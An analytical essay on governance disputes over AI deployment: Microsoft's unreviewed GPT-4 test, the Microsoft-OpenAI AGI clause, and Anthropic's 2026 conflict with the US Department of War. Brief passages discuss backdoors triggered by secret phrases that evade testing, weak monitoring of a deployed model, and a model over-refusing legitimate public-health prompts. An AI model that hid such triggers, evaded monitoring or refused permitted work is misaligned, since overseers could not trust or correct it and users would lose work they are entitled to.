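Microsoft's trial exposed members of the public to a model that the joint panel had not yet reviewed, which is what an advance review is meant to prevent. If Microsoft received OpenAI's reported advice against the test, the missed review was not just an administrative oversight. The case also gives little support to the claim that small tests catch problems early, since a forum complaint described hostile replies in November and the public version produced similar ones in February. That evidence is limited,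 because one complaint does not show how often the problem occurred, and the February version might have been worse without the test.

The disagreement is largely about how well a co-deployer can tell which of its own tests are harmless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each joint review causes a delay as bad as 1 unit of harm, and that one test in 50 would cause 100 units of harm that a review would prevent. Reviewing all 50 tests would then cause delays as bad as 50 units of harm. If Microsoft instead asked for a review only when a test looked dangerous to it, the partners would avoid nearly all of that delay but suffer the harm whenever Microsoft misjudged the dangerous test. Reviewing everything is better only if Microsoft would miss that test about half the time or more.

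If a quicker review cleared each small test in one short meeting at a cost of 0.2, reviewing all 50 would cost 10, and it would be worthwhile even if Microsoft missed the dangerous test only one time in ten. A fast procedure for small tests would therefore have answered much of the product team's objection while keeping the precedent that Campbell wanted.

Business Today (2023), again citing the *Journal*, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft executives had misgivings of their own about the launch of ChatGPT. Both that launch and Microsoft's test surprised OpenAI's directors. Each company seems to have wanted a say in when the other released its products while staying free to set its own timing.

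### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. His claims had time limits of two to three years, and the jury accepted OpenAI's argument that he had known about its plans for a for-profit business long before he sued. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

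The jury therefore did not rule on OpenAI's safety practices or Microsoft's conduct in India. A verdict on the merits might not have settled those matters either. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his aiding-and-abetting claim against Microsoft failed once the jury cleared OpenAI. He would have had to prove that the defendants misused a charity, and a skipped safety review was at most supporting evidence. Lopatto (2026) doubted that Campbell's testimony belonged in the case, since she had not witnessed any decision about Musk's donations.

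She gave her account of the India test under oath, and Microsoft's confirmation that it used GPT-4 there supports it. No court has decided whether the test broke an agreement between the two companies.

### Why the review did not stop the test

If the press reports are right that Microsoft needed clearance, the safety board had a veto over the release. But a veto stops a partner only if the partner asks for permission or someone else can stop it. Microsoft had the means to go ahead without permission, since OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's servers, some Microsoft teams had the weights, and Bing's users were Microsoft's customers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the safety board had formal authority over the release and Microsoft had real authority.

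A contract term would have had the same weakness, because it would have given OpenAI grounds for complaint after a breach but could not have kept a model out of Bing. Altman testified that Microsoft may commercialise OpenAI's technology only as far as OpenAI does, and gets nothing that OpenAI holds back for safety reasons. He was describing the licence as it stood in 2026, and its terms may have been different in 2022. With Claude on Azure, by contrast, Anthropic runs the models itself, so Microsoft could hardly offer its customers an unreleased version without Anthropic's cooperation.

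The second weakness was that outsiders could not see the breach. Bing's users saw the replies but not the name of the model, and Microsoft held the records of their conversations. The forum complaint in November 2022 showed that a chatbot was rude, but not that Microsoft had skipped a review. When the *New York Times* asked Microsoft directly, Microsoft gave a wrong answer. Inside OpenAI, a director learned of the breach because one employee chose to mention it.

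The directors relied on Microsoft and OpenAI's managers to tell them about breaches, and both had reasons to stay quiet. Microsoft wanted to get ahead in search. OpenAI's managers needed Microsoft's computers and money, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. Whatever Altman's motives, an executive in that position has little to gain from telling the directors that the main investor has ignored a safety rule. A duty to report breaches straight to the directors would have bypassed the managers, though someone at Microsoft or OpenAI would still have had to make the report.

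As in the early-release example, detection deters a partner only if a penalty follows. The breach in India was discovered, and the directors knew of it before they briefly fired Altman in November 2023, but none of the accounts mentions any penalty for Microsoft. OpenAI could have threatened to end the partnership, but the threat would have been hard to believe because OpenAI relied on Microsoft to train its next model.

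The safety board would have been harder to ignore if a model could not run in a product until someone outside the product team enabled it. For instance, OpenAI could have held back the weights or served the model itself until the review was complete. Either arrangement would have slowed Microsoft somewhat in its race with Google, and Microsoft would have had to accept it before receiving a copy of the model.

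## Case record: Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft could test GPT-4 in India before the safety board's review because it already had access to the model. Its agreements with OpenAI determined what it could use, for how long and on whose servers. From 2019, one clause excluded any AGI that OpenAI achieved from Microsoft's licence. The companies rewrote the terms several times and agreed to remove the clause, which OpenAI had never invoked.

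| Terms | What Microsoft could use | What would end or narrow its rights | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Technology short of AGI | AGI, defined by comparison with human work | OpenAI's nonprofit directors |
| 2023, as reported | The same | A system able to earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI's nonprofit directors |
| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI; research methods until 2030 at the latest | AGI would end research access and exclusivity | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |
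| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032, without exclusivity | The date | Nobody |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said its research needed a great deal of money for computing, and that building a product, the obvious way to raise it, would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

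OpenAI also said it could hold technology back by refusing to license it. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. If the contract matched that description, OpenAI held the residual control rights over everything it had not yet invented.

Microsoft got a veto over some of OpenAI's corporate decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describing Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions", which included mergers, payouts to investors and changes to the company's structure. Approval required the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft had no seat on the board.

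The directors could therefore cut Microsoft off from future technology by declaring AGI, and Microsoft could stop OpenAI from reorganising. Neither power mattered much while OpenAI was a research laboratory with little to sell.

### What a declaration was worth

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six nonprofit directors would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make. The definition of AGI also left the directors wide discretion. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asked whether anyone could measure a system's ability to do most work without first deploying it, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. A model might read scans better than radiologists for years before a hospital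 let it work alone.

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's report of the agreement.

Accountants can measure profit more easily than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor measure of danger. A system might help someone design a weapon long before it could earn $100 billion, and a popular, harmless chatbot might earn that much without coming close to AGI. The parties could also dispute whether the test had been met, because it depended on the ability to generate the profit, which is a forecast. The definition did protect investors well. Microsoft would lose access to new technology only once that technology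 could pay the early investors everything they were owed, so the clause was closer to a repayment condition than a safety measure.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that access to OpenAI's future models is worth 40 to Microsoft, and that OpenAI could sell the same access elsewhere for 30. OpenAI's directors declare AGI although the technology falls short of it. Microsoft sues, at a cost of 5 to each company, and the definition is so vague that each side is equally likely to win. OpenAI expects to gain 10 from the false declaration (half of 30, minus 5), and Microsoft expects to lose 25 (half of 40, plus 5). Together they expect to lose 15, so both would be better off if Microsoft bought out the clause for between 10 and 25.

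The clause hurts OpenAI even if its directors are honest, because Microsoft has to allow for a false declaration when it decides how much to invest. Microsoft had a lot at stake. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that the company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. In an April 2022 email, according to GeekWire, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

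By 2025 the two chief executives also disagreed about the prospect of AGI. Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare it, and Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it, according to Futurism's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Windows Central mentioned unconfirmed claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI early to leave the deal, on the strength of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Because OpenAI's directors alone would decide whether AGI had been reached, Microsoft had reason to worry whether or not the claims were true.

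### The November 2023 crisis

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came mainly from being the most likely source of OpenAI's next $10 billion, and never depended much on Microsoft's formal rights. In 2022, the goal OpenAI staff heard about most was $100 million in revenue. Murati testified that Altman told her the company had to reach it to keep Microsoft's investment coming. A minister or regulator would have needed a law to change a laboratory's priorities that much.

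OpenAI's directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, in a phone call from Murati, whom the directors had picked as interim chief executive. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could register on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key colleagues. By Tuesday night Altman was back in his job, with a new board.

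Staff who resign usually lose their unvested shares, so a threat to leave is expensive to carry out. Microsoft's offer removed most of that expense. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left in charge of a company with few researchers, while its main investor employed the people who had left. They had the legal right to fire Altman and followed the company's rules in doing so, but they couldn't prevent the decision from being reversed.

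Microsoft may have made less difference than this suggests. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign, and people with their skills could have found work at Google or started a company. Nadella described the offer as a way to stop that. The directors also weakened their own position. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason for the firing and called their handling of it "amateur city".

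The choice of new directors is better evidence of Microsoft's influence. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman had started the conversation, and that the board could have ignored his views. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director.

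Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, got a seat even though Microsoft's Smith thought he was too risky a choice. Still, Microsoft was commenting on the replacements for directors who were supposed to be able to overrule it, including Toner and McCauley, the two who had complained that managers withheld information from them. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

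None of this broke a rule. Even if a nonprofit writes its mission into its charter and keeps every vote, an investor that supplies its computers and could employ its staff can limit what its directors dare to do. The remedy would have to address the computers and the hiring directly, for example with a second cloud supplier, or a promise by the investor not to hire the developer's staff for a year after a dispute. Such a promise would take away the employees' best alternative to a board they distrusted.

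### Two vetoes, traded in 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up the structure that capped its investors' profits. It needed Microsoft's approval, and it had to make the change by the end of 2025 because a large investment led by SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI but agreed that its approval rights covered the restructuring.

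In June 2025 The Decoder described a report by The Information that Microsoft was withholding its approval in order to get rid of the AGI clause. There were also rumours that OpenAI might take legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. This is the hold-up problem in both directions, because each company controlled something the other needed and had put in too much money to walk away.

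The settlement came on 28 October 2025. In the version published by OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. A verified declaration would also end the revenue-sharing agreement, Microsoft's exclusive licence and its Azure cloud's exclusive right to host OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

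In the deal that secured its approval of the restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay under set limits on computing power. It received about 27% of the restructured company.

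In the earlier example, a panel that rejects nine false declarations in ten would reduce OpenAI's expected gain from making one to 3, which is less than the 5 it would spend arguing its case. If the panel accepts nine true declarations in ten, making one is still worth 22 after that expense. A competent and neutral panel is therefore useful to both sides. The companies didn't publish who would appoint its members or what evidence the panel would use.

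The panel also had no power to start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, perhaps to avoid regulators or public alarm, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The 2019 clause had also depended on OpenAI choosing to declare AGI, though the company's potential savings on revenue sharing may make silence seem unlikely.

### Safety conditions after the restructuring

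Microsoft's rights after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies did not define the guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they were appropriate. In 2019 Brockman had said that OpenAI could refuse to license a technology for the sake of its mission. The published 2025 terms gave Microsoft the models by default and left the limits to be worked out, which puts the burden on whoever wants to withhold a model.

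Officials in California and Delaware were concerned that the old structure put OpenAI's duty to the public in conflict with its investors' rewards. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now oversees a public benefit corporation that must advance its mission and consider all its stakeholders. How much control the foundation has is debatable. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, but after the restructuring GeekWire described the nonprofit as a minority shareholder in a company it had once controlled.

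Even a safety committee with full power to halt OpenAI's releases could restrict Microsoft only through the licence. Altman testified in 2026 that Microsoft may sell only what OpenAI itself sells. If so, halting a release at OpenAI would also stop Microsoft from selling the model. But the October terms confirmed Microsoft's rights to model weights, and its research rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. Microsoft could therefore have a legitimate copy of a model that the committee had stopped, and the committee would be relying on Microsoft's restraint, as the joint safety board did in India.

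### Selling through Amazon

Azure's exclusive right to host the API suited a simple product, in which a customer sent a model some text and got text back. These requests are stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. By 2026 OpenAI was also selling agents, which work on a task for hours, use several tools and sometimes wait for a person's approval. An agent needs a runtime environment, which is software that tracks what the agent has done so far.

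On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents. The companies would also build a stateful runtime environment for agents on AWS. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

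*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* pointed out that the design kept the new product outside Microsoft's exclusive right. For example, an insurer using an agent to settle a claim could keep the claim's history, its documents and the manager's approval in the environment on AWS. The insurer would be Amazon's customer, but each time the agent needed a model's output, it would send a stateless request to a model that Microsoft hosted on Azure.

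Microsoft and OpenAI put out a joint statement the same day saying that nothing in their relationship had changed. The version from OpenAI (2026) said their agreements had always contemplated collaborations like Amazon's. It also said that Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs, that the AGI definition was unchanged, and that Microsoft would get a share of revenue from OpenAI's deals with other clouds. The companies' October summary had reserved "API products" for Azure and let "non-API products" run anywhere, without using the word "stateless", though the full contract may have used it all along. Either way, OpenAI had a strong reason to put as much of a new product as possible outside Azure's exclusivity, and Microsoft had a reason to interpret that exclusivity broadly.

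Contracts can't easily prevent this. A clause reserving "all access to OpenAI's models" for Azure would have prevented it, but it would also have stopped OpenAI from serving customers whose data was already on AWS, and OpenAI would have wanted more money for it. Microsoft shared in OpenAI's revenue and owned about a quarter of the company, so it had less to lose from a sale through Amazon than an ordinary supplier would.

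The companies dropped this distinction in new terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud, though they would normally ship first on Azure. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same rate, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so Directions on Microsoft saw the new terms largely as official permission for what OpenAI was doing anyway.

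Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. He is clearly right about the payments. Microsoft's access to models had stopped depending on AGI the previous October, and exclusivity, which AGI would have ended, was gone. The companies didn't mention the expert panel or the research methods, so the October rule that Microsoft's rights to those methods end in 2030 or at AGI, whichever comes first, may have survived.

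The cap on OpenAI's payments is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cited. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) put the rate at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which neither company has confirmed. If both numbers are right, the payments stop once OpenAI has earned another $190 billion, or at the end of 2030 if that comes sooner. Under the October terms, they could have ended at an unknown date if a panel verified a declaration that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, so billions of dollars depended on the panel's view of a disputed concept. Microsoft gave up the chance of larger payments, and OpenAI can no longer stop paying early by making such a declaration. Both can now forecast the amount, which is very useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

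The Decoder reported that the clause's original purpose was to keep AGI from commercial use. The public, whom the clause was meant to protect, had no part in the trade. If keeping AGI from commercial use would have spared the public an expected harm of 50 in the earlier example, the companies would still have agreed to drop the clause for a price between 10 and 25, because neither would have taken that harm into account.

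But the clause may not have been worth 50 to anyone. A declaration would have taken AGI away from Microsoft and left it with OpenAI, which by 2025 was one of the largest sellers of AI products. The public would have benefited only if OpenAI's directors had used the technology more carefully than Microsoft would have, and after November 2023 those directors had good reason to be cautious about crossing their main investor. Microsoft would also have kept the models it already had.

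### Whether the mission needed the money

OpenAI has defended these deals in much the same way since 2019. It says it could not make AGI safe and widely beneficial unless it was among those building it, and that building it took more money than donors would give. Nadella defended Microsoft's investment in court, saying the company had taken an enormous risk on a laboratory that no one else was willing to fund and could have lost everything. He said the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world".

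The first half of this is hard to dispute. Musk gave $38 million, and Microsoft's first investment was 26 times that. Amazon and Google had both supplied OpenAI with computing before 2019. This weakens the claim that nobody else was interested, but these were ordinary computing deals. Amazon's offered $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft had turned down a larger request in 2017 because of the cost.

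The second half is weaker. On cross-examination, Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. A cap on investors' returns was supposed to leave the surplus to the mission. But Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining". In January 2023 Smith told Microsoft's board to expect a return of $92 billion on $13 billion. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps.

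OpenAI had also said that licensing would spare it from becoming a product company. By February 2021 Altman was telling Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and two years later he was discussing with Nadella when to start charging for ChatGPT. He has since said that OpenAI would have picked a different structure if it had known it would become a product company and need such large investments. The capital argument is right that a laboratory without money has no influence over how others deploy AI, but that doesn't show that the 2019 terms were the only ones available, or that their safeguards would remain after the next round of fundraising.

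OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and this growth helped it win back the right to choose its cloud suppliers and to sell through Microsoft's rivals. In Lerner and Merges's sample of biotechnology firms, the richer ones also gave up fewer rights. A developer that expects to grow should therefore avoid signing permanent terms while it is short of money, though its partner has good reason to ask for them.

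Microsoft now depends on OpenAI as well. It took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, and its stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%, Infobae reported. In August, The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* described a memo telling Microsoft's engineers to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default, since Microsoft had already paid for the rights. Either company could seriously damage the other by leaving, so both are less likely to enforce a safety rule if doing so would end the partnership. Amazon plans to invest 50 times as much in OpenAI as Microsoft first did, and it also wants to sell OpenAI's products.

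## Case record: AI developers and the US Department of War

Microsoft and OpenAI settled their disputes by trading rights because the worst either could do to the other was sue or leave, but a government can take stronger action against a developer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reviewed the government's actions under different laws and disagreed.

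### The "all lawful uses" clause

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding to fire.

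The department did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

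In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would now have broken a general rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, continued to exchange drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

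Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other because they treated Anthropic as both dangerous and essential.

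Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump told agencies to stop using its technology and gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The two sides were still close to a deal. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he needed only one more change. According to the email quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the department wanted a clause on domestic surveillance to read "in accordance with" the law instead of "only as permitted under" it. The wording may have decided which side benefited from gaps in the law. Suppose the department bought the location records of millions of people and asked Claude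 to map each person's movements. If no law mentioned this kind of analysis, the department could say it was in accordance with the law because it broke none, but Anthropic could argue that no law permitted it.

### Knowledge of the model and accountability for its use

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how Claude fails. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". On that basis Anthropic concluded that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Even a system that was right 99.5% of the time would misjudge 50 people if it had to decide whether each of 10,000 was a legitimate target. A commander who had seen Claude perform well at intelligence analysis might not expect such errors.

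Anthropic defended its limits on surveillance by arguing that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that the law was not written for what AI makes possible. A developer has special knowledge of the first problem but not of the second, which legislators are supposed to fix. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. That is a good reason for a company to turn down work, but it gives the company no special authority over how the military does that work.

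The department's best argument is about who should decide how the military uses AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Officials answer to an elected president, and courts can stop them if they break the law, whereas Amodei answers to Anthropic's board. Korinek and Balwit's warning about well-meaning parties imposing their own view of society's preferences applies here, although officials can misread those preferences too.

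The department also objected on practical grounds that the limits left open who would decide borderline cases. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operations. But a base under attack by a drone swarm can't wait for a phone call, and needing the supplier's approval would have made it a step in the chain of command even if it always agreed.

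RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to it. The department still took the executive's question as a warning that Anthropic might interpret the contract differently in the next operation.

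Anthropic could answer that declining work is not a veto if the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to one. But Anthropic was the first leading AI company to run its models on the government's classified networks, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove them. Until a replacement was working, a refusal could have left a military unit without a tool it relied on.

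The partners might have compromised on weapons. The department's rules already require rigorous testing before it uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, so the contract could have lifted the weapons limit once Claude passed a test that both sides accepted. A test could not have settled the legal part of the surveillance dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the government should be allowed to do.

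### What Anthropic could see

Claude's commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes step in. Claude Gov had a much weaker safeguard that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Lin found that the usage policy for the department's work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, view the prompts or directly see how the department used the model. It also could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running.

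These findings rest mainly on sworn statements by Anthropic's chief science officer and by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Both had reason to say that Anthropic lacked access, because the government had accused the company of being able to sabotage Claude. But the department ran the model on its own systems, so it was in a good position to contradict them, and it offered no evidence that they were wrong. The findings are therefore unusually reliable for a dispute of this kind.

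Anthropic therefore had no direct way to detect a breach of the limits it was fighting to keep. In the early-release example, a penalty deterred the co-deployer only if the developer had some chance of catching a breach. Here, Anthropic's chance of catching one depended on a leak, a court case or a remark by a contractor. The limits could still have mattered, because military lawyers read contracts and many officials follow them even when nobody is watching, but they would have done little against an official determined to ignore them.

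Training a model to refuse certain requests gives its developer some control after delivery, but refusals depend on what the model can recognise. Claude might refuse to choose which person a drone should shoot. If an analyst asked it to summarise a thousand phone records, it would have no reliable way to tell a fraud investigation from one small part of a mass surveillance programme. Contracts deal with the purpose of a request, which usually doesn't appear in the prompt.

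The findings also undermine the department's main stated fear. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government's lawyers stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. But the department decides when to install a new model, and both the department and the cloud companies that host the model test it first. Lin said the government had offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate.

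Tests can miss hidden faults. If a fault affects one in 1,000 prompts of the kind testers use, they have a 61% chance of missing it after 500 prompts and a 5% chance after 3,000. A fault that appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase could go undetected through almost any number of tests. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the argument applies equally to the suppliers the government kept.

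The department had stronger evidence that Claude might refuse legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. But if Claude made a similar refusal during a battle, people might die before anyone could fix it.

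### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of them in separate courts. Lin heard the case about the narrower statute, the president's order and Hegseth's announcement. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and ruled two to one for the department on 25 September 2026.

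| | California district court, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in dispute | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract |
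| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no chance to respond first | Yes, it could respond afterwards |
| Could a milder step have worked? | The department showed no sign of having considered one | The department could choose a clean break |

Both statutes mention sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions to a product. The one in the D.C. case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He read the statute as making a supplier's motive irrelevant, and wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would fail to engage, because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions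 through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy technically, which seems to contradict Katsas, but both can be partly right. Anthropic can train its next model to refuse a recognisable task, but it can't stop the department from using the current one for a purpose the model doesn't recognise. Katsas's point is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because a model is more likely to recognise an order to fire than a surveillance task.

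Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean the same sort of conduct as the hostile and deceptive acts listed before it, and that Congress was thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic, by contrast, builds its restrictions openly. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly summarises her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition.

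Katsas's reading fits the phrase "any person" and the absence of the word "adversary", but its breadth is a weakness. The National Law Review pointed out that an ordinary software company might qualify because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Every leading AI company also trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training counts as manipulation, the definition does little to distinguish developers, and whom to exclude depends mostly on what the secretary regards as a risk.

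The D.C. Circuit held that its reading of the statutes was compatible with Lin's, because only the statute in her case required hostile intent. The courts disagreed, however, about why the department acted. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that it had kept pursuing a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin thought the continued talks showed the opposite, because she saw one part of the government close to agreement while another was making a public example of the company.

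Michael's memo supports both accounts. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. If Anthropic had refused in private, the department would probably still have stopped buying Claude, because Hegseth's January order required the lawful-use term in every AI contract. It seems much less likely that the department would have told every military supplier to stop all business with Anthropic. Hegseth's own lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority to order that. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore strongest for the wider boycott, while Katsas's explanation is most plausible for the department's own purchases.

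The government's behaviour afterwards also makes it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the department also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This conduct fits better with the D.C. Circuit's view that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm.

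Neither court required the department to buy Claude. Lin said the department was free to choose its suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit let it keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. So a developer can lose a government customer over its usage policy, and the courts disagreed about how much further the government may go to punish the developer.

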